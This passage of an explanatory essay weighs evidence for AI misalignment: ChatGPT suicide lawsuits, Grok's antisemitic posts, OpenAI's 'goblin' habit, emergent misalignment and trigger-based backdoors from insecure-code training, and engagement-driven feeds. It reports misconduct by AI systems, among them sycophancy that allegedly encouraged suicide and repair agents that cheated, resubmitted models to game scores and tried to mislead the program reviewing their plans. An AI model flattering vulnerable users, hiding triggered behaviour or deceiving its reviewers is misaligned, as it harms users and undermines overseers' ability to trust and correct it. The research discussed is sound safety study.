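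Other plaintiffs make similar claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

A court in San Francisco is handling a group of these cases together, and Tech Justice Law expects its three cases to join them. In late 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Eight US states have also sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately on 14 October but have the same lawyers, and that many of their claims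 resemble earlier ones against Meta.

These are allegations, and OpenAI's admission that the April version of its model behaved badly does not prove them. OpenAI has not admitted that the model caused anyone's death. The April update also lasted less than a week, whereas the three new complaints describe months of conversations.

To win a lawsuit, a family may have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death, which is hard when so much else in the person's life could have contributed. Evidence of misalignment doesn't require that proof. If the transcripts show a chatbot encouraging a teenager to die, that is evidence of a bad tendency even if a court decides that he would have died anyway. The number of lawsuits is weak evidence, however, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if it had no effect on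 them.

### Grok's instructions and OpenAI's goblins

A chatbot's character can also change for reasons unrelated to pleasing users. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. The posts followed a change to its standing instructions, which now told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI apologised and removed the instructions.

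People at xAI chose those words and could delete them. They had not asked for antisemitism, though, and a different model might have responded to the same instructions by merely being rude, so Grok's training probably played some part. But the instructions were the obvious thing to fix.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more trivial problem that was harder to remove. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI did not find the cause until after it released GPT-5.4 several months later.

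At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality using a reward signal for playful language. Staff found that in 76.2% of the datasets, this signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

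The signal applied only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI thinks it strengthened the habit by reusing some of the model's goblin answers as examples in later training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction telling the model to stop mentioning goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool.

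Grok's posts followed an instruction that people had chosen, while the goblins throughout ChatGPT's responses came from unintended generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned in one setting to others. An investigator can often tell the two causes apart by deleting the suspect instruction and running the model again, since a habit that came from training will usually remain.

The goblins did no harm, but they are better evidence about misalignment than Grok's far uglier posts. They show that a reward can change a model's behaviour in situations where the developer never meant it to apply, and that the developer can take months to find out why. OpenAI could also search for the word "goblin", an advantage it may not have next time. For example, it couldn't find a habit of giving slightly worse advice to anxious users by searching for one word.

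### Bad code and villainous answers

Unintended generalisation can also make a model malicious. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment, later published in *Nature*, in which they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when asked unrelated questions, it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and suggested poisoning a husband.

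It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They also varied the training to find the cause of this behaviour. The table draws on Quanta Magazine and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

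| Training examples | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure answers, with no warning | Broadly misaligned |
| Only 500 different insecure answers | Little misalignment |
| The same requests with secure answers | No misalignment |
| The same insecure answers, but the user asks for insecure code for teaching | No misalignment |
| Insecure answers only when a trigger appears in the request | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
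| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions |

The teaching experiment is the most revealing because the code was equally bad, but the model did not turn malicious when the user had asked for bad code. The model that did turn malicious therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, as well as how to write it.

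The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Other researchers got malicious answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical or financial advice.

This is good evidence that a narrow fault in training can have broad, unintended effects, but weaker evidence that a model will pursue a harmful goal. Even after training on 6,000 bad examples, the model answered about 94% of the larger set of questions without malice. Owain Evans, who led the project, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent". An agent that wanted to enslave humanity in one reply and offered harmless advice in the next would make little progress on a plan.

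### The characters inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked out the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the model was trained on bad advice, and adjusted each one to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

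The strongest feature was one they called the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an unmodified GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better, so the feature helps cause the misaligned behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, as it learns to predict human text. If a developer then trains it to give bad advice, playing a villain is, in their view, an easy way to fit the new examples, and the model takes on the villain's other traits as well. Models also took on such traits when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, and some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

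*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, Oxford and elsewhere, studies the opposite character, the helpful assistant that companies want. The researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's usual assistant. Reviewers and consultants were close to it, while ghosts and bards were far from it.

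Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in long conversations with the models they were studying. The models stayed close to the assistant character during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the model's own nature, even though the simulated users were not trying to get past any safeguards. Models far from the assistant character were also more likely to comply with harmful requests. In one conversation with a distressed user, Meta's Llama 3.3 drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

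This resembles what the lawsuits describe and suggests that flattery may not be the only cause. A chatbot might begin a conversation as a sensible assistant and gradually lose that character in response to a vulnerable user. But the study used simulated users and did not examine ChatGPT, so it cannot explain any particular death. The study also tested a remedy, which was to limit how far the models' internal activity could move from that of the assistant character. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the models' character, without reducing their ability on four standard tests.

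### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Later work has confirmed the main effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

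Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred good examples could undo the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths were similar. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B, so this doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it is a reason to check for the same difference in length before relying on quick repairs.

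*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that harmless training data can have a similar effect. Models trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, and models trained on scatological ones 4.52%, compared with the 4.01% other researchers had found for insecure code. Either models turn malicious more easily than Betley and colleagues' control experiments suggest, or the test is partly counting something other than malice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, warning that the measured rate depends on the judge model, the threshold and the questions, and that a model can look misaligned when it has only become less capable.

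Comparing a trained model with its original is therefore more reliable than looking at any single percentage. If one model is reported as "6% misaligned" and another as 4%, the first is not necessarily more dangerous.

### A fault or a way to please customers?

There is a good case for regarding sycophancy as small-scale misalignment. OpenAI's rules discouraged it, and a model that can give honest criticism when asked can do better. Training rewarded a stand-in for what people wanted, and the model learned to satisfy the stand-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also doing what had earned high scores in training.

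The other view is that sycophancy is a product decision. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to feel more intuitive, chose to reward users' approval, and released the update despite its testers' doubts because users liked it. Tech Justice Law goes further and alleges that OpenAI designed its models to exploit users' vulnerabilities and keep them talking. If a company makes its chatbot flattering because flattery sells, the chatbot is doing what its developer intended. It may still be bad for users, but in that case the company's aims conflict with theirs. Critics have made the same complaint about social media feeds that maximise engagement.

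The April update fits both descriptions, at different stages. OpenAI chose the reward and launched the update, but it apparently did not intend the flattery, since it withdrew the update within days. Milder sycophancy is harder to classify. If a company knew its model was somewhat too agreeable and kept it that way because customers came back, what began as a fault would have become the company's decision. Internal records of what OpenAI knew and when, which may come out in the lawsuits, would be better evidence on this than the model's outputs.

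Calling sycophancy small-scale misalignment can also suggest too much about what a larger version would be like. A model can flatter users without planning or concealing anything, and any system that learns from approval will probably do so to some degree, whether or not more capable systems will pursue dangerous goals. Sycophancy is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether they will. It is much stronger evidence that developers can give a model a tendency they did not want and release it to hundreds of millions of people before they notice.

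### Fixing the faults that people can see

If developers can remove such tendencies once they know about them, the remaining danger comes from the ones they have not found. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to remove ten known failures from small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and building on whatever worked.

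The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

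For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The repairs were also far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full setup closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

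Agents can help with larger models too. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%.

The success on unseen tests is modest evidence that fixing visible faults can reduce hidden ones, because it suggests that the agents changed a general tendency and did not just teach the model to pass particular tests. But the unseen tests covered the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues point out that agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

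Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence that a fault can survive after its visible signs disappear. When they retrained their insecure-code model on good health advice, its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a model they had repaired with secure code. In another experiment, when only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona had already become more active, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

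Betley and colleagues' trigger experiment is a still clearer warning. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so a tester who didn't know about it could have run thousands of ordinary conversations and found nothing. A safe model would have been just as likely to produce those good results, so they would be no evidence about the hidden fault.

Chen and colleagues found that the repair agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They add that these agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

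Researchers could test directly whether repairing visible faults also removes hidden ones. They could train a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, have agents repair the ten visible failures without telling them about the trigger, and then activate it. If the model no longer misbehaved, progress on visible faults would be much more reassuring than it is now.

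## Recommender systems as a possible existing case of misaligned optimisation

Recommender systems choose the posts and videos each social media user sees. Companies were training them to attract clicks and comments long before chatbots learned to flatter users for good ratings. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that these systems have already done great harm by pursuing the wrong objective. If he is right, misalignment has been affecting billions of people for years, and there is no need to infer it from a few cases of AI systems deleting databases.

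### How a feed could gain by changing its users

Russell describes a system that is rewarded whenever a user clicks on something it recommends. The system can get more clicks by learning what each user likes and recommending that. Over a longer period, though, it may get even more by changing what users like, because some people are easier to predict than others. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are especially predictable, so pushing users towards the extremes would increase the system's reward. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because the system simply repeats whatever gets clicks. Russell lists consequences ranging from the resurgence of fascism to, potentially, the end of NATO.

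This is a special case of a broader argument, which Quanta Magazine (2020) summarises. Nobody can list everything people care about and weight each item correctly, so a machine that maximises a fixed reward will neglect whatever the list leaves out. Here, the reward leaves out any change in the user.

What a recommender system shows depends heavily on how far ahead it optimises. In an invented example, a user gets one article a day, either a balanced report or a partisan attack. The user clicks on 50% of balanced reports and, at first, 40% of attacks. But each attack they see raises the chance that they click on the next one by 2 percentage points, to a maximum of 80%.

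A one-step optimiser picks whichever article is more likely to get a click today. It shows a balanced report every day, and the user's tastes don't change. A many-step optimiser that maximises clicks over 100 days shows attack articles from the start.

| Days so far | Expected clicks, balanced reports only | Expected clicks, attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
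| 100 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

The many-step optimiser gets fewer clicks at first, catches up on day 11 and finishes with about 52% more. By the end, a user who initially preferred balanced reports clicks on four out of five attacks.

A one-step optimiser can have the same effect by accident. If the user had started with a 52% chance of clicking on attacks, the optimiser would have shown one every day from the first, and the user's tastes would have ended up the same. But it will never give up clicks today to change somebody's tastes, so it can only strengthen preferences that are already the strongest.

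The example also depends on tastes being easy to change. If each attack raised the chance of a click by only 0.1 points, 100 days of attacks would earn about 45 clicks, and even the many-step optimiser would keep showing balanced reports. Sceptics of Russell's argument doubt that feeds can change people enough to make it worthwhile, when guessing their existing tastes better brings in so many clicks.

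### One-step and many-step systems in practice

The ranking systems that outsiders know most about look closer to the one-step kind. As of April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, such as whether the user would reply or linger for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

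Some recommender systems also optimise over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over longer periods, and cites work by YouTube and Meta that improved the performance of real products. This makes Russell's mechanism possible on real platforms, but it does not show that those systems learned to increase engagement by changing users' tastes.

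Carroll and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulation. They represented tastes as positions on a circle and started all the simulated users near the same point. They made users' choices less random at two other points, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. Across 1,000 simulated runs, a one-step recommender averaged 5.71 for engagement, and one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 7.49, about 31% more. The reinforcement learning recommender drove users far from their original tastes and crowded them into one region. The one-step recommender did this much less strongly.

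The researchers also scored the items users chose against the users' original tastes. On this measure, the one-step recommender scored 1.99 and the many-step one −0.08, so the feed that the many-step recommender's users came to enjoy would have given them nothing when they started. When the researchers added a penalty for shifting users' tastes, the many-step recommender's score on this measure rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below its earlier level, and a company would have to accept a loss like that voluntarily.

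None of this shows what happens on YouTube. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulated world in which manipulation would be rewarded, and used an existing economic model in which people drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning will find such a strategy if there is one. They say that nobody has measured how much this manipulation happens in practice.

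### Facebook's points for comments

The best-documented failure of a real feed is simpler than the one Russell describes. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from finding relevant content to promoting "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it.

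In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) also found a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. To measure meaningful interaction, the company gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, then applied multipliers based on how the people involved were connected.

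A comment earned the same points whether it was kind or furious. Ignoring the multipliers, a post that drew 100 angry replies would earn 3,000 points, while one that drew 2,000 likes and no replies would earn 2,000.

Publishers and politicians soon noticed the effects of the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was amplifying angry voices, and many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

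Publishers and parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own nastiness, so their estimates deserve some caution. The company's spokesman also pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But Facebook's own researchers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate, reached much the same view as the publishers.

In this case, it was mostly the people writing the posts who adapted. The documents describe political parties and publishers working out what the formula rewarded, which can happen even if the ranking system only optimises for the next click. Facebook's experience therefore supports Russell's general point about badly chosen rewards, but not the more alarming claim that feeds learn to change their readers.

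Facebook took years to correct the problem. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for such posts, but only for political and health information and only in a few countries. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. Facebook announced a broader move away from such signals for political content in August 2021, about three years after the first user surveys.

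### What Twitter users said they wanted

If a feed serves its users well, they should say they want what it shows them. Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

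The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18.

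Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a poor stand-in for what users said they wanted, at least for political tweets. It was not bad for tweets in general, which is a much milder conclusion than Russell's.

Asking people what they want only partly solves the problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from users' political opponents disappeared. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common. Stated preferences are also a proxy objective, and maximising them might give people a more comfortable feed with fewer opposing views.

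### Whether feeds change people

A feed can show people angry tweets without making them angrier people. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers ran several large experiments to test whether changing people's feeds would change their politics.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different content, including more from untrustworthy sources. But their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

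Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They demoted posts from politically like-minded sources for some users, so that these posts made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% for the rest. They found no effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured, including hostility to the other party. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

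Another experiment in the series removed reshared posts, the feature Facebook's data scientists had blamed, but this didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. These results would be hard to dismiss as company propaganda, because the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

But the participants had been using these feeds for years, and removing an influence may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested switching in both directions between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to use one or the other for about seven weeks.

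Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds.

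Of the field evidence, this study comes closest to supporting Russell's claim, because the feed changed what people later chose and the change persisted without the algorithm. The result rests on only about 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect is about the size of the smallest one that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. The study also provides no evidence that the algorithm favoured conservative posts to make users more predictable.

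*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a study by the company's own researchers, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The study predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, so his politics cannot be the whole explanation for the tilt. The tilt may have been an unintended by-product of ranking by engagement, though neither study establishes this.

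Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find one, in an experiment reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) and published in *Science* in 2025. They targeted hostile posts instead of replacing the whole algorithm. Their browser extension used a language model to score political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. It then moved hostile posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

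The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, and its 1,256 participants had changed feeds for the last seven. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to roughly three years of change in American polarisation. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the effects may not have lasted.

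Piccardi and colleagues also found no statistically significant loss of engagement, which tentatively suggests that a company could make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement. However, users who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could easily be chance in a study this small, but they would matter to a company if they were real. X could find out whether they are real by running the same test on a few million users.

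Together, the experiments support modest effects on some attitudes, which depend on what is in the feed and whether people are new to it. They do not support the claim that engagement algorithms are mainly responsible for polarisation, let alone fascism. They also could not easily detect the slower effect on parties and publishers that Facebook's documents describe, because when everybody's posts become nastier, the control group sees them too.

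### The addiction cases

In 2026, American courts considered another harm from the same pursuit of engagement. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta. The Los Angeles plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to AP (2026).

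A much larger case ended in August without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children and had hidden the harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The sum is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety.

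The verdicts do not settle whether social media is addictive. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts dispute this idea, on which the verdicts depend. It also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. A jury's finding about one woman is also weak evidence about the average teenager.

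The cases are more useful as evidence that Meta was in control. The states accused Meta of choosing these features, not of failing to understand its algorithm. Under the settlement, Meta will cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop notifying them during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. It could have made these changes earlier without any advance in AI research.

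### A misaligned system or a misaligned company?

Recommender systems resemble, in several ways, the misalignment that researchers fear. Facebook wanted people to have meaningful conversations, but its formula rewarded the number of comments instead. The formula affected nearly three billion users, and nobody at the company seems to have wanted Polish politics to become nastier. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

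But the system followed its formula exactly, and people could edit the formula. In early tests, less false content spread when Facebook removed part of the boost for reshared political and health posts. The ranking system did nothing to get around the new rule. Zuckerberg held back from going further because he worried about engagement, which Facebook sold to advertisers for nearly all of its $86 billion in annual revenue.

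Facebook's feed probably counted as misaligned for a few months in 2018. By April 2020 at the latest, Zuckerberg knew about the problem and had decided that fixing it might not be worth the drawbacks. From then on, the company had knowingly accepted what the feed was doing, and the conflict was between the company's aims and those of its users and the public.

The delay is therefore poor evidence of a loss of control, although people who liken feeds to runaway AI often cite it. The harm continued mainly because stopping it would have cost money. A better test is whether the harm stops promptly when the owner changes the objective. If it does, the owner was in control all along. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, continued after the reward that had caused them was gone.

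A company that gives up engagement may lose users to a rival that doesn't, so Zuckerberg had less freedom than a list of things he could change suggests. But governments can remove that excuse by imposing the same limits on every company, without solving any technical problem.

If both sides of the debate over the analogy are right, recommender systems, like sycophancy, provide almost no evidence that AI will pursue goals nobody gave it. They provide much better evidence about safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces have arguably failed here, and Facebook's documents show how. Its staff found the fault, traced it to particular parts of the formula and proposed changes, but the chief executive limited the fix.

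Evidence for Russell's stronger claim would change this assessment, because a system that had learned by itself to meet its objective by changing people would have a tendency nobody gave it. A platform could test for this by randomly assigning users to a recommender that optimises either one step ahead or many steps ahead for a year, then offering both groups the same articles and comparing their choices. The experiment is practical, since Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed as a control group for its own research.

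AI companies could face both problems in the same product. If an agent's habit of overstating its success keeps customers happy, managers will have a reason to put off fixing it, as Facebook's did. The habit may then remain even after they change the reward.

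## Whether attention to misuse crowds misalignment out of policy

A law against voice-cloning fraud would have an obvious criminal to punish, and the police and regulators who already deal with fraud could enforce it. There is no obvious criminal or existing enforcer when an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it. Some people who fear misalignment therefore worry that attention to misuse will take up the time, money and legal wording that misalignment would need. Critics of the AI safety movement worry instead that talk of human extinction distracts governments from the harm AI is already doing.

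### How one danger could displace another

Legislators have limited time, but attention to misuse doesn't necessarily crowd out misalignment. Crowding out happens if a committee always spends five days a year on AI, because a day on deepfakes leaves one day fewer for misalignment. But if a deepfake scandal persuades the committee to spend ten days on AI, misalignment may get more time too, an effect called spillover.

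Officials may also take some dangers more seriously than others. A participant in an AI safety forum predicted that national security officials would react most strongly to AI that could design new weapons, hack vital infrastructure or suddenly strengthen an army. They might dismiss a model copying itself as an oddity that the developer had already fixed. Alarm about weapons would bring AI more attention but do little for measures aimed specifically at misalignment.

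Legal wording can also leave out misalignment. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, one of the bills listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would ban using AI to impersonate somebody "with intent to defraud". That would cover a gang that clones a voice to steal money. But if a company's AI agent cloned a supplier's voice to get an invoice approved, and nobody had asked it to, the law probably wouldn't apply to the company or its agent, because no person would have intended fraud.

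CSIS judges that policymakers know misuse better than misalignment, which fits the claim that attention to misuse crowds misalignment out of policy. However, CSIS made this judgement before the July 2026 disclosures and supports it with no survey of legislators or count of bills. Misalignment may simply be less familiar because it is harder to explain. CSIS complains that people use the term for very different behaviours, from ordinary errors to deliberate deception.

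### The opposite claim, tested on 10,800 people

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain.

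Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, though only the third experiment included all three questions.

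The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about them. Ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

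One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the same adjustment. The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 participants, and found no such drop. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

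This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments, because Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, but a committee chair has limited time, and a morning spent on bioweapons is not available for biased hiring software.

The article also doesn't report whether headlines about immediate harms reduced concern about existential risks, which would test the crowding-out claim more directly. Another researcher could check, because one group read only about immediate harms and the data are public. The test would still be imperfect, because immediate harms such as bias and job losses are mostly not misuse, and not every existential risk involves misalignment.

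*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support the broader claim that concern about one danger from AI usually strengthens concern about others. The 0.18-point rise fits that claim, but the effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the test. Their results are stronger evidence that concern about one danger doesn't reduce concern about others than that it increases it.

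After extinction became a major topic in spring 2023, governments and funders mostly seem to have kept addressing other harms from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November is a partial exception, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

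Campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about present harms even if they worry more about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. But supporters who join because they worry about their jobs may want laws about jobs, which would do nothing about misalignment.

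### Two institutes without "safety" in their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. In June the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave priority to "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In both cases attention to misuse looks like it crowded out misalignment, because nearly all the examples officials chose were misuse.

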